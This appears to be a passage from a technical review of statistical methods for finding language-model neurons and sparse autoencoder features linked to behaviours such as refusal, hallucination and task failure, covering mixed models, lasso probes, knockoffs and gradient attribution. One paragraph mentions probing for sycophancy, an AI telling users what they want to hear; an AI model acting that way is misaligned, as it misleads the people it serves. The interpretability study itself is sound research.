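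The team tested this on brain scans of 8,662 people from the UK Biobank, with 652,283 measurements per person. They kept the real scans but simulated each trait from 10, 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen vertices plus noise, so they knew which vertices it depended on. They used Bonferroni correction and counted a cluster of significant vertices as false if it contained none of the chosen ones. About 60% or more of the significant clusters were false with ordinary regressions that adjusted for age, sex and head size, compared with below 17% with mixed models.

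When the simulated trait had nothing to do with the brain, ordinary regression behaved correctly, producing one or more false positives in fewer than 3% of simulations. The false clusters appeared only when some vertices did affect the trait, because other vertices were correlated with them. These correlated vertices do have a marginal association with the trait, which becomes more significant as the sample grows. They count as errors only if the goal is to find the vertices that determine the trait, rather than all those that vary with it.

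With mixed models, between 49% and 72% of the simulations still had at least one false cluster, despite the strict correction. The mixed models also detected slightly fewer of the true vertices, partly because the vertex under test appears in both $x_j$ and $X$. The term with $X$ therefore absorbs some of the vertex's effect. Leaving the vertex out of $X$ would avoid this, but would require rebuilding the model's largest matrix for every vertex.

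The number of vertices a trait depended on affected detection more than the choice of model did. Both models found about 70% of the relevant vertices when a trait depended on 10, but fewer than 5% when it depended on 1,000. The real traits looked more like the 1,000-vertex case. All vertices together accounted for about 51% of the variation in body mass index, but the mixed model found only five significant clusters, and the best vertex in each explained less than 1%. For a measure of intelligence, all vertices together accounted for 17% of the variation, but no cluster was significant.

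The method would suit a language model, where a screen for refusal also returns many units that only correlate with the relevant ones. With 10,000 prompts and 131,072 units, the main calculations take about $10^{13}$ steps, which a modern graphics processor can handle easily. The estimate of how much of the behaviour all units explain together would be useful by itself. If that share is large but few units are significant, the behaviour is probably spread over many units. If the share is small and few units are significant, the layer may hold little linear information about the behaviour.

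### Joint searches for a few neurons

Sparse probing assumes the opposite, that a handful of units is enough. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most $k$ neurons, for over 100 properties in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Comparing accuracy across values of $k$ roughly shows how widely a model spreads each property.

There are over 11 billion ways to choose three neurons out of 4,096, so the researchers first kept the neurons with the largest differences in means. They then searched among those with an algorithm that provably finds the best set of $k$ neurons when $k$ is small. The first step is a mass-univariate screen, so a suppressor with no difference in means would never reach the joint search.

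The phrase "social security" was their clearest example of superposition. Three neurons in one early layer were active for it, but each was also active for many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Summing the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in their data, because other phrases seldom activated all three neurons at once. In the middle layers, by contrast, some individual neurons responded almost exclusively to French text, and others to code in Go. A screen that tests each neuron separately would therefore detect French text and Go code well but "social security" poorly.

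A probe that is accurate with three neurons but not with one does not prove superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the property "living female soccer player". A model could have one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer, each with a single clear meaning, and a probe would still need all three. They also warn that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that are redundant with those already selected.

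Researchers have since used joint models to look for neurons linked to behaviours. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning a confident but false answer. They asked six models trivia questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For every MLP neuron, they measured the size of its contribution relative to the MLP's whole output, averaged separately over the tokens of the answer and over the other tokens. They then trained a logistic regression on all the neurons at once, with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights:

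$$\min_\theta\; -\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda\,\|\theta\|_1$$

This penalty, known as the lasso, sets most weights to exactly zero. The team called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, a classifier that used only H-neurons identified hallucinations on new trivia questions with 77% accuracy, while one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 62%. Random neurons did better on trivia than the 50% expected from guessing in all six models, which suggests that information about hallucination is spread far beyond the H-neurons.

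In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined whether these lists show where a behaviour is located in the network. They repeated the search in Gemma-3-4B with stricter labels and three sets of questions. The selected neurons still detected hallucinations. With only 8 neurons, the probe scored a hallucinated answer about biomedicine higher than a correct one 97% of the time. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the lasso had left out.

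The lasso chooses almost arbitrarily among neurons with similar activations. If two neurons are near copies, the penalty $|\theta_1| + |\theta_2|$ is the same however the weight is divided between them, so which one stays depends on small chance variations in the data. A penalty on squared weights is lowest when the weight is divided equally. When Cavus and colleagues switched to that penalty and selected the same number of top neurons, only 0% to 25% of the lasso's choices were among them.

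They also repeated the lasso on resampled versions of the data and measured the agreement between two lists of neurons as the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the question set. The trivia and biomedical lists shared 4 neurons, far more than chance would produce, but no neuron appeared on all three sets' lists. The probes predict hallucination, but many other sets of neurons could do so about as well.

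Zhao and colleagues cite this weakness as their reason for testing neurons one at a time. They argue that when neurons greatly outnumber prompts, the data cannot determine a probe's weights, and a neuron with a large weight may merely correlate with harmfulness. They are right about the weights, but testing each neuron separately also measures only correlation, and it includes every neuron in a correlated group instead of picking one. Its advantage is that it shows reproducibly, and with a known error rate, whether each neuron on its own correlates with harmfulness, which is a simpler question.

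### What joint models cost

The t of 7.1 in the dilution example assumed that the researcher already knew the direction. Usually they have to estimate it, and the natural estimate is the difference between the two groups' average activations. With 100 prompts per group, each of the 4,096 entries has a sampling error with variance 2/100. The errors add up to a squared length of about 82, against 1 for the true difference. On new prompts, the estimated direction then has a Cohen's $d$ of about

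$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2m/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 82}} \approx 0.11$$

where $m$ is the number of units. This is hardly better than the 0.1 of a single relevant unit. Reaching a $d$ of 0.5, half the true value, takes about 2,700 prompts per group. A probe that also has to learn how the units' noise correlates would typically need more.

Alternatively, the researcher can assume that few units matter. If they knew which 100 units differed between the groups, $m$ would be 100, and the same 100 prompts per group would give a $d$ of 0.58. The lasso is meant to give this benefit without knowing the units in advance. It works best when the relevant units are few, have strong effects and correlate only weakly with the others. Gao and colleagues relied heavily on the assumption that few units matter, because Gemma-3-4B has 348,160 MLP neurons and their 2,000 responses gave only about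 4,000 rows of data.

When noise is independent across units, joint models do not make it easier to identify the individual units. With 10,000 prompts per group, each of the 100 units has an expected t of 7.1 in a separate test but about 6.3 in a regression on all 100, because the other 99 units already predict part of the behaviour. Joint models are worth using when units share noise that the model can cancel, or when the aim is to predict the behaviour.

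The mixed model assumes many small effects, while the lasso assumes a few large ones, and accurate predictions don't show which assumption is true. A researcher can fit both and check whether the same units stand out. If they don't, the units may be the wrong coordinates for a sparse description, which is the reason for training SAEs. In that case, the choice among correlated units also needs its own error rate, which a method called knockoffs can provide.

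## Testing sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons

An SAE could let a screen detect a difference that is spread too thinly across neurons to show up in any one of them. In the earlier example, a difference of one standard deviation was spread over 100 units, so each unit had an expected t of only 0.7 with 100 prompts per group. If an SAE had learned the direction those units form, a single feature would carry the whole difference and have an expected t of about 7.1. The Bonferroni threshold for 65,536 features at this sample size is about 5.1, so a screen would very probably find that feature.

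Testing sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons works only if each property has its own feature, which is active whenever the property is present. The features also have to include whatever the behaviour depends on, and each has to be active often enough to test. In practice, these conditions all hold only partly.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B had one feature that was active on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with an uppercase "L". They consider this kind of split fairly harmless because both features are easy to recognise. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general,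 and notes that splitting gets worse as SAEs grow.

Feature splitting can cause a screen to miss a strong effect. Suppose a property is present in 200 of 500 refused prompts and 20 of 500 answered ones. A single SAE feature that is active exactly when the property is present would have a t-statistic of about 15. If the SAE instead splits the property into 20 features, each active on 10 refused prompts and 1 answered one, Fisher's exact test gives each a p-value of about 0.01, which is far too large to be significant after correction for 65,536 tests.

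A feature split may not reflect anything in the model. In a calculation from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the data came from just two clusters in 100 dimensions, yet a random code with 1,000 entries had a lower training loss than the best code with two. Researchers can partly undo splitting by grouping SAE features whose decoder directions are similar and testing each group's total activation, as long as the grouping doesn't use the behaviour label.

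Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE feature that seemed to detect tokens beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its decoder direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating this feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", but ablating it had no significant effect when the researchers removed that component first.

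This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is then $w_1 + w_2$. An SAE with one entry for each property rebuilds this vector by setting both entries to 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the decoder direction of the "short" entry is $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$ instead, that entry can rebuild the vector alone with a value of $\sqrt2$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the code with the lower penalty, in which the "starts with S" entry is zero on "short".

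Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial example with four properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one property occurred only together with another, the SAE feature for the more general property stopped responding when both were present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Researchers who choose a wide, sparse SAE to get units with narrower meanings should therefore expect more of these gaps.

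Absorption can make a relevant SAE feature look unrelated to a behaviour. Suppose a feature for weapons does not activate on requests about explosives because a narrower feature activates instead. If most of the refused prompts in a screen are about explosives, the weapons feature's activation will differ little between refused and answered prompts. If the answered prompts include harmless questions about swords, the feature may even seem to predict that the model will answer. A smaller SAE tends to do the opposite and merge correlated properties into one feature.

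### What the code leaves out

A screen of SAE features can't find anything the SAE failed to encode. The reconstruction error $x - \hat x$ contains whatever the SAE left out, and it can be large. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in one layer's activations unexplained.

An important behaviour can account for very little of the variance in a layer's activations. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1, and equal numbers of refused and answered prompts differ by one standard deviation along some direction. The difference adds 0.25 to a total variance of 4,096, or about 0.006%, so an SAE can leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Conversely, in one case from the review, an SAE used 593 of its features for the direction with the highest variance, although changing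 that direction had no effect on the model's output beyond the first token.

Researchers can check for information the SAE fails to capture by training a linear probe on its reconstruction error, $x - \hat x$. If the probe predicts refusal well, the layer contains information about refusal that a screen of the SAE features would miss.

### More tests and fewer active prompts

The larger number of tests reduces statistical power only a little, because the Bonferroni threshold rises slowly. Going from 4,096 tests to 65,536 raises the threshold for t from about 4.4 to 4.9 in large samples, and 28% more prompts offset the increase.

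Rare activation is a bigger obstacle. With equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, an SAE feature that is active only on refused ones must be active on about 22 of them to pass a Bonferroni correction for 65,536 tests. Features in He and colleagues' sparsest SAEs are active on an average of one token in 800, so a researcher who reads only the last token of 1,000 prompts would see a typical feature active about once. If the researcher instead recorded whether the feature was active anywhere in each 50-token prompt, it would count as active on about 60 prompts, assuming its activity were spread evenly over the tokens.

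The list of significant SAE features also depends on which SAE the researcher uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes two SAEs with 3,072 features each, trained on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starts. 94% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other with a similar decoder direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In another study, the features that reappeared across training runs carried most of the information useful for prediction. Repeating a screen with a second SAE is therefore a reasonable check, although agreement doesn't rule out an error that both SAEs make, such as absorption.

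### A screen for failures in GPT-2 small

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) screened SAE features in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model, for association with mistakes on indirect object identification. In this task, the model should continue a text such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

They generated 300 prompts from four sentence templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects. The model gave the right name on 239 prompts (79.7%) and failed on 61. For each prompt, they took the residual stream at the input to layer 8, encoded it with a public SAE that has 24,576 features, and averaged each feature over the last three tokens. They ran a Welch test on every feature and corrected the p-values with Holm's procedure rather than controlling the false discovery rate, because they planned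 to interpret the significant features by hand.

The screen found 146 significant SAE features, and 105 features had an absolute Cohen's $d$ above 0.8. Feature 17,491 had the largest effect ($d$ = 2.93). Its average activation was 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Its Welch's t-statistic was 11.4, while the ordinary t-statistic would be about 20, because its activation varied much more on failed prompts.

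Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, has automatically generated descriptions of this feature that refer to cryptographic keys. One of the eight objects in the prompts was "the keys". Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought the word might activate a representation of encryption that interfered with the model's choice of name.

A simpler explanation is that feature 17,491 detects the word "keys", and prompts with that word are hard for GPT-2 small. The phrase "the keys" appeared in 45 of the 300 prompts. The model failed on 42 of those 45, but on 19 of the other 255. The feature was active on 42 failed prompts and 3 successful ones, the same counts as for the phrase.

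Moghadasi and Ghaderi also trained logistic regressions to predict failure and measured their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. The table adds the AUC, calculated from the counts above, of a rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys".

| Predictor of failure | AUC |
|---|---|
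| The word "keys" | 0.838 |
| Top SAE feature | 0.839 |
| Top 10 SAE features | 0.837 |
| Top 50 SAE features | 0.920 |
| Top 100 SAE features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 SAE features | 0.933 |
| Raw residual stream, 768 coordinates | 0.929 |

The top SAE feature predicts failure about as well as the word "keys" does. Adding the next nine features doesn't improve the prediction, although each has a $d$ of at least 2.66, so they probably respond to "keys" as well. The 146 significant features therefore represent far fewer than 146 separate findings.

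The raw residual stream predicted as well as the top 100 SAE features, so the SAE made the signal easier to interpret but didn't improve prediction. The comparison may slightly favour the SAE features, because the researchers ranked them by $d$ only once and may have used all 300 prompts, including those that later tested the classifier.

### Further checks on the "keys" feature

To test whether feature 17,491 caused the failures, Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted its contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts. Accuracy should have risen if the feature was responsible, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. This is evidence against the feature alone causing the failures, though the cause may lie before layer 8 or involve several features. If the other nine top features also respond to "keys", removing one of the ten leaves plenty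 of information about the word.

The researchers then repeated the screen with five random seeds, including the original. Each seed generated a different set of 300 prompts, while the SAE stayed the same. The failure rate on "keys" prompts was between 75.0% and 93.3% in every run, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original. Feature 7,536 ranked first in two of the other runs, and features 10,960 and 19,149 in one each. All three had been in the top five in the original run, within 0.15 of the largest $d$. The top feature therefore changes because several features respond to much the same prompts and are nearly tied, while the link between "keys" and failure is stable.

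They also removed the "keys" prompts and screened the remaining 255. Only 5 SAE features were significant, compared with 146 before, and the largest $d$ was about 1.4. Some of this drop comes from the smaller sample. Under the researchers' conservative degrees of freedom, a feature that varies equally in both groups needs a $d$ of about 0.75 to pass with 61 failures, but about 1.6 with 19. Features with moderate effects could therefore have lost significance even if they had nothing to do with "keys".

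Including the object as a covariate would have exposed the confound from the start. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had no reason to expect a problem, because earlier work treated the eight objects as interchangeable. Their screen showed that one object changes the model's accuracy by more than 80 percentage points, which is useful to anyone testing models on this task.

The label "cryptographic keys" made the wrong explanation more persuasive. Such labels usually come from the texts on which a feature is most active, and people easily find patterns in those texts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment with the language model BERT in which annotators saw a pattern in the top texts for 80% of real coordinates and 82% of random directions, but in 14% of randomly chosen groups of sentences.

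### How knockoffs work

Model-X knockoffs, introduced in *Panning for Gold* (2016), test whether each SAE feature is associated with the behaviour given all the other features. They also control the false discovery rate among the selected features.

The method creates a fake copy, or knockoff, of each SAE feature. A knockoff imitates the original's relations with all the other features, but has no link to the behaviour beyond what the originals already contain. The procedure has four steps:

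1. Generate a knockoff $\tilde x_j$ for every SAE feature $x_j$ without using the behaviour labels.
2. Fit one model that predicts the behaviour from all the originals and knockoffs together, such as a logistic regression with a lasso penalty.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's coefficient from the size of its original's: $W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
4. Find the smallest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies the condition below, and select every SAE feature with $W_j \ge \tau$.

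$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the chosen false discovery rate. If an SAE feature adds no predictive information beyond the other features, it and its knockoff are interchangeable in the model, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive ones are false. If 30 features have a $W_j$ of at least 0.5 and 2 have a $W_j$ of −0.5 or less, the estimated share of false positives is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%. At a $q$ of 0.1, the procedure selects either no features or at least ten, because the numerator is never below 1.

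The guarantee requires that swapping any SAE feature with its knockoff leave the joint distribution of all the originals and knockoffs unchanged. Generating such knockoffs requires knowing how the SAE features are distributed, which nobody does exactly. The usual substitute treats them as jointly normal, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\tilde x = x - S\Sigma^{-1}x + u, \qquad u \sim N(0,\; 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S)$$

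Here $x$ is the vector of activations on one prompt, with each feature's mean subtracted, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries $s_j$ control how much each knockoff differs from its original feature. Larger values of $s_j$ make real effects easier to detect, but strong correlations between SAE features limit how large they can be.

### Knockoffs on Pythia-70M

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used knockoffs to look for SAE features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, too many to estimate their covariance matrix reliably, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This filter doesn't use the sentiment labels, but it discards most of the rare features. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the knockoff procedure selected 129 of the 512.

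Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which describes SAE features poorly. The false-discovery guarantee therefore depends on an assumption of normality, although Enkhbayar says it does not. With exact knockoffs, the guarantee would hold without that assumption. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. If a feature is 1 on 5% of sentences and 0 on the rest, values drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance are negative about 41% of the time and almost never exactly zero. The original and its knockoff are then easy to tell apart, which breaks the swap condition.

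Knockoffs that assume normally distributed data don't always produce too many false discoveries when the data isn't normal. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested them on several kinds of simulated data. They controlled the false discovery rate for genetic data with the values 0, 1 and 2, but not for heavy-tailed data or for variables that were mostly zero. In *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019), a related method controlled the rate on data that took almost only the values −2, 0 and 2. Those values are symmetric around zero, whereas SAE features are never negative and occasionally very large.

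Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain part of this robustness in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*. They prove that normal knockoffs control the false discovery rate in large samples for some statistics that depend only on means and covariances. They suspect that the knockoffs have to match the data more closely for statistics that use more than that. Enkhbayar's coefficients come from a logistic regression, so the proof doesn't clearly apply to them.

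The actual error rate for the 129 features is therefore unknown, but researchers could estimate it using a check that *Deep Knockoffs* recommends. They would keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from, say, 50 known SAE features, and run the whole procedure many times. Any selected feature outside the 50 would be a false discovery. They could also use better knockoffs. *GRIP2* (2026) converts each variable to a normal scale by rank, generates knockoffs on that scale, and converts them back to the original values. *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) starts from a distribution designed for counts with many zeros.

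### What it means when a feature is not selected

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 SAE features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The result doesn't support the claim about the 75%, because controlling the false discovery rate limits errors among the selected features but doesn't limit how many real ones the procedure misses.

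Knockoffs test conditional association, so the procedure can also miss informative features that are redundant with each other. It would probably miss some of the top ten features in the GPT-2 audit, because they seem to respond to the same word.

Such near-duplicates can weaken the test for every other feature. Enkhbayar used the same $s$ for all 512 SAE features and kept it at or below twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. If just two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, $s$ can be at most about 0.02. The knockoff of any other feature with variance 1 then has a correlation of at least about 0.98 with its original, so the two are hard to distinguish.

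The study's results are weak evidence that some unselected features carry information. Their average $W_j$ was 0.011. If they were all noise, the average should have been slightly below zero, because the selection had already removed the largest positive values, but the difference is small. Enkhbayar also describes features with strongly negative $W_j$ as misleading, but the method assumes that noise produces such values and uses them to set the threshold.

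An ordinary screen of the same 512 features would help interpret the result. If a feature passes the screen but not the knockoff procedure, then probably either the feature is redundant or the procedure lacked the power to select it. A feature that fails both may be unrelated to sentiment, if the sample was large enough to detect an effect of interest.

### SAE features against raw activations

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE features with raw activations as predictors on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Most of their results come from the last token of each prompt at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. For the raw activations,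 they tried five methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

They picked the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. Directly comparing the best SAE probe with the best alternative would have favoured SAEs, because trying many of them gives more chances to do well by luck. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

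The researchers had expected SAE features to help most when data were poor, since a short list of meaningful units should be harder to overfit. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes and randomly flipped labels. SAE probes did better on some tasks but gave no meaningful improvement on average. They also generalised worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. For example, one SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

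An earlier report found a slight advantage for SAE features on one dataset, using each feature's highest activation across the prompt instead of its last-token value. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks. SAE probes that used the highest activation beat probes on the last token's raw activations in 19.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. The SAE probes' share fell to 8.7% when the comparison also included a raw-activation probe that learned which tokens to weight, so much of their apparent advantage came from using more tokens.

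The researchers acknowledge that better SAE probes might change the result. They cite a study in which SAE probes using every feature beat probes on raw activations in safety-related tasks, though the study compared them only with single-token probes. Even a perfect SAE might offer only a small advantage, because a linear probe can already read a direction from the raw activations.

Later work mostly agrees with these earlier findings. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known properties, so wrong labels can't affect the comparison. Linear probes on the activations had an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE, where F1 accounts for both missed and false detections. The probes had correct labels for every property, which researchers seldom have for a real model, but the gap shows that the SAEs were losing information.

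In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) study behaviours with only a few examples. They used the same kind of SAE probe, and in their spam-detection task an SAE with about 262,000 features did worse than one with about 16,000. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that standardising the difference in means helps when a probe uses fewer than 32 SAE features but matters little when it uses more, so a screen that aims for a short list should rank by a standardised effect size, or at least report one.

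For a screen, it matters more whether SAE features make the result easier to understand, and *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) suggests that they can. In a study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a probe on SAE features was less accurate than one on the residual stream. But nearly all its weights were close to zero, and the few large ones gave the researchers a short list of features to investigate. The residual-stream probe spread its weight over many coordinates.

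Short lists of features can also reveal problems in the data. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. An ordinary probe could have led them to the same discovery, because it was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. The SAE feature was easier to examine because a public catalogue already listed texts that activated it.

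## From association to causal effect

A significant result for a unit in a refusal screen is evidence only that the unit carries information about refusal, meaning that its activation helps predict whether the model will refuse. Researchers may be tempted to draw two stronger claims from it. One is that the model uses the unit, meaning that later layers rely on it when they produce the refusal. The other, which a researcher needs in order to control the model, is that changing the unit would change how often the model refuses.

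Each claim can be true when another is false. If two units always have the same activation and later layers read only one of them, both pass the screen with the same t-statistic, but changing the unread unit does nothing. A unit that is zero on every prompt plays no part in the model's normal refusals, yet setting it to 50 might cause refusals. A model can also use a unit whose removal changes little, because other units compensate. The "keys" feature in GPT-2 small predicted failure very well, but removing it did not restore the right answers.

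### What recordings leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts generally cannot determine what an edit to the activations would do. Suppose unit A has the values 1 and 3 on two prompts, unit B is 0 on both, and the output is 2 and 6, respectively. The output could be $2A$, $2A + 5B$ or $2A - 5B$. All three formulas fit the recordings perfectly, so every correlation, t-statistic and probe weight is the same under each. Yet raising B by 1 would change the output by 0, 5 or −5, depending on the formula.

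The general proof has the same form. Let $H$ be the vector of activations at all the token positions, $F(H)$ the output, and $V$ the space spanned by the differences between the observed activation vectors. Take any vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and any observed activation vector $x_1$, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_1)$$

On every observed prompt, $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and the two functions agree. If an intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations, and the edit averages $\bar u$ over the prompts, then its average effects under the two functions differ by $\bar u^\top\zeta$. Unless $\bar u$ lies in $V$, some choice of $\zeta$ makes the average effect any given real number. No statistic computed from the same recordings can tell the two functions apart, because it would have the same value under both.

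Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length in tokens. No group in their evaluation data had more than 11 prompts, so $V$ had at most 10 dimensions out of many thousands. For a typical edit along one SAE feature's direction, more than 99.9% of its length lay outside $V$. More varied prompts would enlarge $V$, and the argument would no longer apply if the activations varied in every direction. The argument also covers any function that fits the recordings, whereas a researcher has the actual network and can calculate how it responds to an edit.

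### Attribution from one backward pass

The direct way to find a unit's effect is to change it and run the model again. For 65,536 SAE features and 1,000 prompts, that takes about 65 million runs. Attribution estimates all these effects from gradients. The gradient lists how fast the output would change with a small change in each activation, and a single backward pass, the calculation used in training, produces the whole list for one prompt. The estimated effect of an edit is the gradient multiplied by the edit:

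$$\hat\Delta = \nabla F(H)^\top \Delta(H)$$

If a neuron's activation is 2 and its gradient is 0.3, setting it to zero has an estimated effect of −0.6. For an SAE feature, the edit is along the feature's decoder direction, so one matrix multiplication turns the gradient into estimates for every feature. Guo and colleagues call the average over prompts, $\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(H)^\top\Delta(H)]$, the intervention attribution. It is specific to an edit, so removing a unit has a different attribution from adding a fixed amount to it at the last token.

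### Three reasons a regression slope misleads

A regression also implies a prediction about an edit. Suppose a probe reads one score $S$, such as the activation along an SAE feature's direction at the last token, and the output rises by $\beta$ for each unit of $S$. If an edit changes $S$ by $\delta$ on average, the probe implies a change in output of $\rho = \beta\delta$. Guo and colleagues split the gap between $\rho$ and the attribution $\alpha$ into three parts. Let $\gamma$ be the average gradient, and let $v = \delta\operatorname{Cov}(H, S)/\operatorname{Var}(S)$ be the change in all the activations that normally goes with a change of $\delta$ in $S$. Then

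$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{(\rho - v^\top\gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)^\top\gamma}_{\text{omitted variables}} - \underbrace{(\alpha - \bar u^\top\gamma)}_{\text{edit–gradient covariance}}$$

The equation is exact, because the terms in the middle cancel.

The Stein residual is the difference between the slope across prompts and the model's average sensitivity to small changes. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations. The omitted-variable term arises because other activations usually rise and fall with $S$, so the slope includes their effects, but the edit holds them fixed. The edit–gradient covariance is zero for an edit of fixed size, but it matters when the size varies between prompts. Ablation, for example, makes the largest change where the unit is most active, and the model may be unusually sensitive on those prompts.

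Guo and colleagues give a minimal example of each term. The table adds the actual effect of making the edit.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe, $\rho$ | Attribution, $\alpha$ | Actual effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ is −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variables |
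| $x$ is 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Edit–gradient covariance |

The middle row is probably the most common case in a language model, where thousands of units vary together. In the bottom row, the probe is exactly right, but the attribution is twice as large as it should be because the edit is big and the output is curved. Attribution is therefore an estimate that also needs checking.

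### Predicted and actual effects in four models

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming a country's language and adding two numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the right answer. They selected SAE features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. Most of the candidate features came from FDFI, a method that scores each feature's importance for predicting the output while allowing for correlations between features. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these scores.

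They first tried steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. For the SAE features with the largest regression slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the actual change in output per unit of steering, depending on the model. The attribution nearly equalled the actual change and was closer to it than the slope was in all 380 cases. The steering steps were very small, so a gradient should do well in this test.

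Ablation is a harder test because it removes a feature completely. The researchers set one SAE feature at a time to zero at every token except the first, and compared the result with both predictions. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual effects within a task.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
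| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe scored worse than a coin toss under a rule that counts a prediction of zero as wrong. It reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there, even if the ablation removes the feature from earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over the prompt rarely had this problem, but the sign of their predictions still differed from the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases, so reading the wrong token explains only part of the poor performance. The gradient usually gave the right direction in the Gemma models too, but it was less reliable for the size of the effect.

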